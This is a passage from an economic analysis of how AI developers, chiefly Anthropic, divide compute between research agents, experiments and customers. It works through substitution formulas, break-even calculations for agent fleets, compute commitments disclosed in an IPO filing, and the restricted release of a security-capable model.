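The two columns are close for the first doubling of agents, so a developer that had only just begun to use them would struggle to tell which column described it. At ten times the original agent labour, the difference is very large. If agents are poor substitutes for experiments, going from 10 to 100 times the original labour raises the pace of research by only 9%, and no number of agents can double the original pace, because experiments limit it. The 30-fold gain in the other column is hardly realistic, since it assumes that agents could replace experiments just as easily at a hundred times the current scale.

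Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, which falls between these two. When experiment compute is fixed, the speedup in algorithmic progress (R) is the square root of the increase in research labour (L). She starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. Better models come partly from larger training runs, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than overall progress, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Under Cobb–Douglas, that requires 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Cotra thinks the multiple may now be about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

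Under the assumptions in the last column of the table, no number of agents could speed up Anthropic's research by 2 to 3 times. If Cotra's estimate is right and AI caused the speed-up, then agents must substitute for experiments better than that column assumes, agents must also be getting more out of each experiment, or the equal weights must be wrong. If agent labour had a weight of three quarters and ρ were −1, agents could raise the pace to at most 4 times the original, instead of 2.

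TasteVal suggests how to account for better experiments in the formula. If an agent gets 1.38 times as much from each GPU-hour, E becomes 1.38 and the compute budget stays the same. With ten times the original agent labour and poor substitution, the pace of research rises from 1.82 to 2.43, a gain of 33%. Doubling the number of agents instead would raise it by 5%. If the gain in TasteVal is real and holds for larger experiments, a developer short of experiment compute would gain much more by letting its existing agents think for longer than by starting more of them.

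### The dispute over experiment compute

Experiments probably already limit what agents can do. Anthropic writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how quickly they get results. When OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August, other training jobs took up most of the freed GPUs within a week, which suggests that researchers had experiments waiting. Agent labour is also growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, growth on that scale would soon make an additional agent nearly worthless.

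On the other side, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its finding carries some weight because it saw data that outsiders can't, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company's spending on each research input reflects its beliefs about what a little more of that input would add. So OpenAI presumably wouldn't have moved so much research compute to agents if it thought they were already waiting for experiments. However, the move is less dramatic if agents started with a tiny share, and OpenAI may have misjudged.

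Agents might also come to need fewer experiments, because an agent that can predict a result doesn't need to use chips to get it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. Their baseline was to guess that each score would match the previous one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's accuracy and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would take until about October 2030 to close 90% of the gap, so prediction is unlikely to remove a shortage of experiment compute soon.

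Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the speed-up could sustain itself without developers adding more people and chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual gain since coding agents arrived at around 9%, not counting improvements in experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that better taste adds about 15% to effective experiment compute per point. If AI ran the whole laboratory, that would be enough to sustain the speed-up under most of the assumptions they consider. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be enough only under the more favourable assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

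METR's result can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic was adding chips as well as agents. Cunningham and colleagues take experiment compute at leading developers to be growing about threefold a year. An acceleration while both inputs were growing shows that the need for experiments had not yet stopped the gains. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer took chips from its experiments, or stopped adding them, to run more agents. The one study Cunningham and colleagues cite that tried to measure substitution between labour and compute directly, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

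A developer could measure the effects of agent labour and experiment compute by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even rough answers to the same question about agents would be informative, because the formula's predictions vary widely with ρ. For a developer with ten times its original agent labour and the original experiment compute, the formula with ρ = −1 predicts a gain of 5% from doubling the agents and 83% from doubling the compute. With ρ = 0.5, the gains are 73% and 21%.

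## When another research agent is worth more than the customer it displaces

A developer should move compute from customers to research as long as the next hour of compute is worth more in research than the contribution it would earn from customers. Contribution is revenue minus the costs the developer avoids by not making the sale, such as payment fees and customer support.

The cost of the chips is usually not one of those avoidable costs. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI's "GPT-5 bundle" of models brought in $6 billion and used $4 billion of inference compute, for a gross profit of about $2 billion. If OpenAI had moved all that compute to research, it would have lost close to $6 billion, because it would still have had to pay for the chips. The loss would have been nearer $2 billion only if OpenAI could have handed the chips back instead of using them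 for research.

The value of another research agent and the value of the customer it displaces both change as a developer moves compute between research and inference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a stylised example in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half for training and half for inference, and earns $150 billion from customers. Amodei said that returns to research are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of research compute adds about the same amount. Another $20 billion of research is therefore worth much less to a developer that already spends $50 billion on it.

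We can use his numbers to test the rule. Each dollar of serving compute earns $3, so if $50 billion is the right research budget, the last dollar of research must also be worth $3. With logarithmic returns, raising the budget to $70 billion would add about $50 billion of research value (150 × ln(70 ÷ 50)) and lose $60 billion of sales. Cutting it to $30 billion would gain at most $60 billion of sales and lose about $77 billion of research value. Patel objected that if AI is progressing quickly, a developer should put more than half its compute into research, since even diminishing returns could be high. He is right that diminishing returns alone don't determine the budget. If the last dollar of research were worth $5 instead of $3, the developer should do more research, however fast that value was falling.

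Amodei concluded that a developer should spend a substantial fraction of its compute on research, neither 5% nor 95%. The fraction stays substantial as the company grows because a better model raises what every hour of serving earns. If the value of research didn't depend on sales, logarithmic returns would make the best research budget a fixed sum, and its share would shrink as the company grew. Gan's economic model of a developer's compute includes this dependence on sales by making the services customers get depend on serving compute multiplied by the quality of the AI model.

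In a simple model, research compute r raises earnings per serving hour in proportion to r^β. If C is all compute, total earnings are proportional to r^β × (C − r), and the best share of compute for research is β ÷ (1 + β). When β is 1, 1% more research compute raises earnings per serving hour by 1%, and the best share is 50%. For 73% to be the best share, β would have to be 2.7, which seems too high for a single year's sales. But research also raises earnings in later years, when the developer may be serving many more customers, and Anthropic's 73% includes free users.

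### Dividing research compute between agents and experiments

The same rule applies within research. The last hour of compute spent on agent inference should add as much value as the last hour spent on experiments or sold to customers. If it does, the lab will split its research budget between agents and experiments in proportion to how much a 1% increase in each would speed up research.

Under the production function used earlier, a developer with ten times its original agent labour and unchanged experiment compute should spend 9% of its combined budget for agents and experiment compute on agents if the two are poor substitutes (ρ = −1), and 76% if they are good substitutes (ρ = 0.5). A developer that spends 30% on agents could therefore have far too many or far too few. Outsiders can't tell which, because Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that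 goes to inference.

An agent that launches experiments can also displace more customers than its own accelerator would have served. Suppose each accelerator earns $4 an hour from customers, and an agent running on one keeps eight more busy with experiments. If all nine would otherwise have served customers, the agent's work must be worth at least $36 an hour to make up for the lost revenue.

### The break-even calculation

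Managers rarely know what an hour of research is worth, but they may be able to estimate what an earlier release would earn. Let F be the contribution a developer forgoes by running a fleet of agents, and g the contribution that each day of earlier release adds. A release that comes D days sooner adds g × D, so the fleet pays for itself if

D ≥ F ÷ g.

Suppose the fleet and its experiments use 100 million accelerator-hours, roughly 46,000 accelerators for 90 days. If each hour would have earned $4 from customers, F is $400 million. If g is $20 million a day, the fleet must bring the release forward by 20 days.

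An extra $20 million a day would be 11% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which averaged $184 million a day. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models had slipped relative to its rivals', though he notes claims that demand is also seasonal. The extra $20 million a day would have added 16 percentage points to third-quarter growth, about a sixth of the slowdown. A g of that size is therefore plausible for a company like Anthropic if weaker models caused much of the slowdown.

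A shortage of compute limits g, however. A developer that is already turning customers away can't serve more of them just because its model has improved. It gains from an earlier release only if each hour of compute earns more, either because customers pay more for the new model or because it needs less compute for the same work.

The table shows how the break-even time depends on the way the developer frees the 100 million hours and on how far ahead of its rivals the new model would be. The values of g are invented.

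| How the developer frees the compute | F | Long lead (g = $40 million) | Short lead (g = $20 million) | Rivals level (g = $5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns away customers who pay $4 an hour | $400 million | 10 days | 20 days | 80 days |
| Rents replacement chips at $2.50 an hour | $250 million | 6 days | 13 days | 50 days |
| Raises its price (elasticity of 2) | $200 million | 5 days | 10 days | 40 days |
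| Raises its price (elasticity of 1.1) | $36 million | 1 day | 2 days | 7 days |

A developer's lead matters because customers will pay a high markup only for something they can't get elsewhere. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 article in the Big Technology newsletter, argues that a developer with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup, but that when several developers have similarly capable models, the profits go to whoever builds the best products on top of them.

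A developer's lead over its rivals doesn't last long. Patel suggested that a developer that stopped training new models would keep its margins for about two months. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months. A developer could easily start a project expecting a g of $20 million and finish it when a day is worth $5 million. Suppose a rival is due to release an equally good model ten days before the developer's planned date. The first ten days of speed-up only let the developer match the rival's release date, so they are worth $5 million each, or $50 million in total. The developer then needs another 17.5 days at $20 million each to break even, which raises the break-even time from 20 days to 27.5.

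#### All internal use at once

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, gave a rough idea of F for all of the company's internal inference in a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. He said that if employees stopped using Anthropic's models, the company "could serve billions of dollars of revenue" with the freed compute. If that means $5 billion a year, and g is $20 million, a year of internal use must bring later models forward by 250 days to break even. If AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.7, as METR's estimates imply, researchers do 1.7 years of work in a year, a gain of about 255 days. With a multiplier of 1.2, the gain is only 73 days.

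With the higher multiplier, the fleet as a whole roughly pays for itself, but this average is little help in deciding whether to add another agent.

#### The compute needed to gain a day

Gan's model offers a way to estimate how many days a given amount of compute buys. In the model, research advances at a pace proportional to

φ × (research compute)^ε,

where φ rises with the capability of the model doing the research. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The baseline scenario lasts 18 months, with half of all compute in capability research and total compute doubling every six months. Moving one percentage point of all compute into research brings the end of that period forward by 0.11 months, or 3.4 days. If ε is 0.3, it gains only 2.4 days.

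One percent of Anthropic's compute cost about $1.1 million a day in the third quarter. If that doubled every six months, it would total about $2 billion over 18 months. If each dollar of compute used for research gives up a dollar of contribution, as it roughly would if the developer could rent replacements, the 3.4 days must be worth $2 billion. All the model improvements in those 18 months would then have to add at least $580 million a day to contribution. That is more than three times Anthropic's total daily revenue in the third quarter, but its revenue more than tripled in the previous six months, so it might well reach that level. If the displaced customers would have paid several dollars per dollar of compute, the required gain rises in proportion.

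The scenario's length and the value of ε are assumptions. Gan also solves for the split that minimises the risk of catastrophe, within limits on delay and lost customer services, and measures those services with an index instead of revenue. The model is useful here for relating compute to time, but it doesn't show how a profit-seeking company should divide its chips.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

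#### Research that speeds up later research

The calculation counts the gain from one release, but a discovery that brings one model forward may help with the next one too. In Gan's equation, a developer that gets 20 days ahead and keeps its research compute constant stays 20 days ahead, regardless of how much research speeds up as models improve, because it follows the same path 20 days earlier. If the research capacity that compute provides is growing, the head start shrinks because the same work would take less time later. In Gan's scenario, that capacity doubles every 12 months, so a 20-day head start shrinks to 10 days after a year.

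Suppose the developer releases three models four months apart, and each adds $20 million for every day it arrives early. A one-day head start on the first is worth 0.79 days on the second and 0.63 on the third, or 2.42 days in total. The break-even time for the $400 million fleet falls from 20 days to about 8. It would fall less if some of the agents' work, such as tuning a particular model, didn't carry over to the next. If progress is accelerating, the same lead in days also becomes a larger lead in capability, which could increase g.

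#### Lower serving costs

Some research reduces the compute needed to serve each customer. Rao said that each recent version of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, had processed tokens more efficiently than the last, and that the company deploys further efficiency improvements between releases. The resulting savings can offset part of F even if the research doesn't speed up any release.

If paying customers used 27% of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter, serving them cost about $2.7 billion. An agent-designed improvement that cut that cost by 5% would free $133 million of compute in a quarter. Subtracting that from the $400 million leaves $267 million and shortens the break-even time to 13 days. If customers are waiting to buy the freed compute at a high price, the improvement is worth more.

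#### Customers who don't come back

F should also include the future sales lost when customers leave for good. Kahn reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Some customers have been thinking about leaving. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company describes the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as existential and growing.

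Suppose the fleet displaces $400 million of contribution over 90 days, and a tenth of that business never returns. The developer loses another $40 million a quarter, or $320 million over two years. F rises to $720 million and the break-even time to 36 days. An earlier release can also win customers who would otherwise have committed to a rival. PitchBook argues in its note that switching costs outlast benchmark leads, so a customer gained or lost during a few weeks of shortage may affect revenue for years.

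#### Data from customers

Customers provide data as well as money. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better AI models increase economic output, which generates data that improves the next models. When a developer turns a customer away, it loses both the revenue and whatever it could have learned from that customer's use.

The correction for lost customer data is probably small for a large developer, because one more ordinary coding session adds little to the millions it has already seen. If replacing the lost data costs $20 million, the break-even time rises by one day. The loss could be much greater if the displaced customers work in a field where the developer has few users, or if the developer has no other way to observe how its agents perform on real work. Internal agents also produce data, but mostly about the developer's own kind of work.

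#### Uncertain results

The 20-day threshold applies to the average result, including fleets that find nothing useful. If a fleet has a 40% chance of success, a successful one must therefore bring the release forward by 50 days. The developer can reduce this by stopping failing work early. Suppose it can tell whether the work will succeed after spending a quarter of the $400 million. It then always spends $100 million and spends the remaining $300 million only 40% of the time, for an average of $220 million. A success now needs to save only 27.5 days. This depends on returning the chips to customers quickly, which Rao said Anthropic can do on a fairly short time horizon.

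The best measurements of what agents contribute are still too imprecise to settle whether the fleet is justified. The compute multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn found for Opus 5.5 implies a saving of about 23 days on a series of experiments that would take an expert 40 days. That is just enough to justify the fleet, but the 95% interval runs from 5 days to 31. The comparison is also with a human expert, whereas the developer wants to know what an extra agent adds to those it already has.

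A developer can also wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, calculates that a developer that starts a year late can follow the full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its total compute has quadrupled by then. The research uses the same amount of compute but leaves a larger share for customers. However, every model also arrives a year late, which at $20 million a day would cost $7.3 billion for a single release. Waiting therefore makes sense only if compute becomes much cheaper or the results are unlikely to be worth much now.

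#### Copying by rivals

The value of an early release also depends on whether rivals catch up through their own research or by copying. Rivals can copy through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's output. Stratechery quotes Anthropic's finding that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

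If rivals will match the new model on a fixed date, releasing it 20 days earlier gives the developer 20 more days alone in the market. If they instead need 90 days after release to copy it, an earlier release only starts those 90 days sooner. Suppose the new model adds $20 million a day before rivals catch up and $5 million a day afterwards. If rivals copy the model, releasing it a day earlier gains $20 million at the start but loses $15 million because the copies also arrive a day earlier. The net gain is $5 million, so the $400 million fleet must bring the release forward by 80 days, rather than 20, to break even.

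A developer can make copying harder by selling its best model to fewer customers, or to none. Big Technology suggests that a developer with a narrow lead might keep its best models to itself and use them to build products its rivals can't match, though this would probably destroy most of its revenue from selling model access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea. A commenter on the forum post *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* asks why the owners of shopping centres lease out their units instead of running the shops. The owners presumably earn more from tenants who know their trade, and an AI developer may likewise earn more by selling access to businesses that know theirs.

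### What rationing shows about the value of research

Instead of making these estimates, we could try to infer the value of research from what developers do. Gan notes that Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and has had more demand than it can serve. Gan concludes that Anthropic holds back compute it could sell, and so must value a unit of research compute at more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers.

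The conclusion follows if customers are waiting to pay the full price for compute that the developer could move to them. But a developer may ration customers for other reasons.

Contracts are one possible explanation for rationing. An extra hour of compute brings in no immediate revenue if it goes to a subscriber on a flat fee, or to a business that hasn't yet used up the minimum it agreed to pay for. Rationing these customers therefore implies very little about the value of research. But Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who paid according to use. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future spending, less than the company's revenue in the second quarter alone. Contracts therefore explain the limits on subscribers better than they explain failed requests from businesses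 that pay by the token.

A forecasting error could also cause the shortage. Amodei told Patel that a developer buys its compute first and demand then determines how much is left for research, so research gets less when demand exceeds the forecast. Rao, however, said Anthropic will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. A bad forecast can explain why Anthropic had too little compute, but not why it protected model development.

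Unsuitable hardware is a weaker explanation for Anthropic, at least for its current chips. Rao said the company uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips interchangeably for internal work and customers. But a cluster in the middle of a large training run is harder to reassign, so some research may continue during a shortage because stopping it would waste the work already done.

Finally, a developer can create a queue by setting its price too low. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from June 2026, describes AI use as still partly subsidised. If customers would pay $6 for an hour that costs them $4, raising the price to $6 would eliminate the queue without taking chips from research. The queue would therefore exist even if the developer placed no special value on research. But a company that charges $4 to build a customer base loses more than $4 when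 it turns away someone who might have stayed for years. If it knowingly does this to protect research, it must value the research even more highly than Gan's argument implies.

Rao's account supports Gan's conclusion better for model development, which has a protected minimum, than for research agents. Rao said teams explain what they would do with more compute and discuss the expected return, so an agent's next hour may be worth only about as much as the customer it displaces. He was also speaking publicly about the company's discipline a few months before it filed to sell shares.

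How a developer allocates new chips would be a better test. If customers who pay by use are waiting when the chips arrive, and the developer gives the chips to its agents, it probably expects the agents to be worth more than those sales. If it gives the chips to the customers, it probably already has as many agents as it thinks are worth running.

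## How revenue needs and competition change the division

The break-even calculation for one more agent holds the developer's stock of chips fixed. Over several years, that stock depends on sales, because revenue pays for new compute and helps attract investment to buy more. The developer uses some of the new compute for research and some to serve customers, which brings in more revenue. A developer that cuts service today to run more agents could therefore have less compute for research later.

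Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of when this happens. Dina reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% the quarter before, when it had rented fewer expensive short-term chips. If that share holds, and 73% of compute spending still goes to uses other than serving paying customers, mostly research, each dollar of lost sales later cuts spending on those uses by about 42 cents (0.58 × 0.73).

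Let m be the revenue that a dollar of compute earns from customers. Moving that dollar to research adds $1 of research compute now and removes 0.42 × m later, so total research compute rises only if

m < 1 ÷ (0.58 × 0.73) ≈ $2.36.

The earlier estimates for Anthropic fall on both sides of this threshold. At the average of $6.37, an extra dollar of research compute today would reduce later research compute by about $2.70. At $1.26, the revenue that came with each added dollar of compute in the third quarter, it would reduce later research compute by 53 cents.

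This treats a dollar of research compute as equally useful whenever it is spent, although research done now can speed up later research. It also assumes that losing a customer's business means losing only the current sale. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were paying roughly nine times as much. A customer who leaves for good takes that growth to a rival. Few customers will repeat a ninefold rise, though, and Kahn quotes Anthropic as expecting its growth rate to decline.

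### Anthropic's stock market listing

Investors' expectations became easier to measure on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold shares at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so buyers were paying mostly for sales they expect in later years. At half that valuation, Anthropic would have had to sell about 11% of the company instead of 5% to raise the same sum.

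Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects shareholders to watch for progress towards a business that doesn't need constant capital from investors and vendors. Outside shareholders have little formal power to insist on that progress. According to the registration statement Anthropic filed in October, the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board. They will influence the division of compute mainly through the price at which Anthropic can sell more shares.

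Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google, one of Anthropic's suppliers, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic missed those targets because it had given too many chips to research, it could lose money it needs for compute. Another supplier, Broadcom, will finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it accrues. A dollar of rent deferred for five years on those terms becomes $1.54, so Anthropic would pay for research on these chips, with interest, out of future sales.

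In the same filing, Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab", the phrase Gan cited as evidence that it values research above sales. It also says it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its compute. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. On that reading the two statements are compatible, because Anthropic expects to keep its customers through research. But a prospectus is written to sell shares, and neither statement commits the company to a particular division of its chips.

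### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, and much of the difference comes from what each includes. Almazora (2026) reported the lowest total in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, written in late September, before the filing was public. The public version of 26 October left the overall total blank, so journalists added up the parts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, combined $417 billion of deals with $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, and described $125.2 billion of chip leases separately. Kahn, using the same document on the same day, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with leases included.

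On 2 November, Anthropic supplied the figure it had previously left blank, reporting $895.4 billion for purchases and leases combined, including agreements signed after 30 September. Its commitment to Google grew by only $6.8 billion between the two filings, so new orders with Google explain very little of the increase. The 10 November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors note that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, or falls under agreements that one side can end. The rest includes at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

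When Anthropic's compute commitments fall due matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Cape Fear Advisors project Anthropic's revenue for the same 12 months under two scenarios. If growth continues at the third quarter's pace, revenue would be $193.6 billion, and the commitments due that year would take 37% of it. If growth slows, revenue would be $81.7 billion, and they would take 87%.

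Slow sales would probably increase research compute at first. Anthropic would still receive the chips it had contracted for, but fewer customers would want them, so using them for internal research agents would displace little revenue. Anthropic could also keep paying for a while, since Mowshowitz estimates its cash before the listing at $131 billion, nearly twice the first year's commitments. Research would suffer later, when the company had to decide how much more compute to order. Existing commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If compute still took 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion a year to cover them, three times the third-quarter rate.

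At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it had too little compute and couldn't pay its bills if it had too much, according to EconoTimes. He said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its scenarios so that it can meet its obligations even if demand is weak. A company that plans this way will usually face more demand than it prepared for. Some of Anthropic's rationing may therefore result from caution about debt, which makes the rationing weaker evidence that research has a high value.

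### Borrowing against future sales

If lenders paid for new chips regardless of sales, a developer could neglect its customers without losing research compute later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to test how much lenders will finance. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders agreed to much of this debt before revenue surged in 2026.

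In the larger deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, investors can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the loans. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on the largest protected portion. The protected lenders are also repaid first, which explains part of the gap, so Broadcom's promise is worth at most 2.75 percentage points to them. In a similar arrangement, Google guarantees the rent that supports $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres.

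Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its best evidence is the unprotected $4.5 billion, because those lenders rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of used chips, but that is only 13% of the deal. The rest shows that investors will lend to Anthropic when Broadcom shares the risk.

The Information, by contrast, called capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies build with borrowed money and are much smaller than Google, so they may well have more trouble borrowing than Anthropic's guarantors do. But Anthropic buys from companies like them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility, and Nscale, a British provider,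 has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs. In November, Anthropic added a warning that capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lost their financing.

Elon Musk wrote on 25 October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. (His own company rents chips to Anthropic, and would gain if competing suppliers couldn't borrow.) The next day, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone were reported to be providing another $63 billion for Anthropic's chips, and Broadcom would again absorb losses in a default. So late in 2026 very large loans were still available to a developer with a strong guarantor. These loans still have to be repaid from sales, so borrowing lets a developer get through a bad quarter but would help little if customers had left for good.

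Money may also stop buying growth once developers are competing for a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far increased their compute faster than the world has. Once they use a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more on how many chips the industry makes, and each developer will have to outbid the others. OpenAI told investors in April that its early build-up of capacity gives it a key advantage over Anthropic. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks the company with the most compelling products is more likely to win, because its users provide the money to buy chips that others would otherwise use, such as the TPUs that Anthropic bought and Google might have kept. He also allows that the company with the most compute could win if more compute is what makes products better, in which case selling too much of it would be a mistake.

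### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also choose not to sell its best model, or to sell it to very few customers. Anthropic did this for security reasons in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, under Project Glasswing. It wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted to use the model for defense first.

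Thompson supports using Mythos to fix software and thinks that if this model isn't a major threat, a later one will be. He also sees a commercial motive beyond the shortage of compute, which is to make it harder for rivals to copy Mythos through distillation. That protects the price of Claude and may make chips cheaper for Anthropic, since other companies will bid less for them if the open models they could run are worse.

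Security and a shortage of chips are both reasons to limit a release to a small group of large companies, so the release alone doesn't show which motive mattered more. The timing of wider access would be better evidence. Thompson's explanation would gain support if Anthropic had opened up a model soon after new chips arrived, with no change in the security risk, and the security explanation would gain support if it had kept the model restricted while chips sat idle. The two explanations are compatible, and Thompson doesn't claim that the danger was invented.

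Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March. Restricting a model's sale can lower the opportunity cost of this internal use, though not to zero, since the same chips could run an older Claude model for customers. Suppose customers would pay $10 for an hour of chip time running the new model and $4 for an hour running the old one. Running its own agents on the new model for an hour costs a developer $10 in lost revenue if it is willing to sell both models, but only $4 if it has ruled out selling the new one for safety reasons. A restriction meant to limit misuse can therefore shift compute towards research agents that run on the same powerful model.

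### The argument for withholding models

In a July 2026 article in Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz asks whether developers might stop selling access to their best models. He expects profits to move from models to the products built on them, because five, six or seven developers may soon share the lead, including Chinese developers of open models and projects at Google, Meta and SpaceX that he regards as insensitive to profit. He thinks old code and stubborn organisations make established software companies slow to build such products, but that these companies can still compete if they can all buy the best model. If a developer keeps that model to itself, it has a strong chance of building the best products. Anthropic has already begun building products of its own, such as Claude Code and Claude Design.

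This plan would change what the developer sells, but it wouldn't by itself free any chips for research, because a customer who uses the developer's own accounting program still needs inference. It would move compute from outside programmers to the developer's products, much as Microsoft puts Copilot ahead of Azure. Research agents would get more compute only if the products earned the same money from fewer chips, or if they sold badly and left chips unused.

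Altman rejected the idea in an interview that same week, though not in response to Kantrowitz. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". OpenAI also has a commercial reason to reassure the businesses that build on its models, so the remark is weak evidence of what it would do if withholding were more profitable.

The loop between revenue and compute is a stronger reason to doubt that Anthropic will do it soon. Kantrowitz concedes that the lost revenue would be a real concern for developers preparing to go public. If businesses that pay by usage still supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, losing a fifth of their spending would cost Anthropic nearly $11 billion a year, about 15% of the compute payments due in the following 12 months. New products might eventually replace that money, but perhaps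 not before the payments are due.

### When rivals are close

Close rivals reduce what a developer earns from an hour of service, which makes research agents cheaper to run. They also make it easier for a neglected customer to leave. Let P be the contribution from the hour, q the chance that turning the customer away ends the relationship, and V the future contribution that the developer would then lose. The cost of taking the hour is

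P + q × V.

Suppose a developer with a clear lead earns $4 from each hour of compute it sells, expects $40 of future contribution for each hour of current use, and has a 2% chance of losing a customer it turns away. Moving an hour from customers to its own research agents costs it $4.80. Then rivals catch up, and the two values fall to $2.50 and $25. If the chance of losing the customer rises to 5%, the cost falls to $3.75 and the developer should run more agents. If the chance rises to 20%, the cost rises to $7.50 and it should run fewer. The cost stays at $4.80 if the chance rises to about 9%.

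Nobody outside the companies knows q, and it surely differs between customers. A business that has built its systems around Claude would need time to switch, but one that sends each task to the cheapest model can leave the same day. Kahn reports that Anthropic is moving business customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with minimum payments in exchange for lower prices. These contracts make customers less likely to leave after a week of poor service. They also give Anthropic a reason to reserve compute for these customers, who may not accept queues when they have to make minimum payments.

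A developer can lose customers through weaker models as well as poor service. In the third-quarter slowdown that Mowshowitz links to weaker models, users disliked several versions of Opus, while he found OpenAI's Astra impressive. If he is right about the cause, a developer that had given customers every chip they wanted but let research fall behind would still have lost some of them. Neglecting either research or service does more harm when there are strong rivals, so we can't tell from increased competition alone which of the two should get the next hour of chip time.

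### Developers with other sources of income

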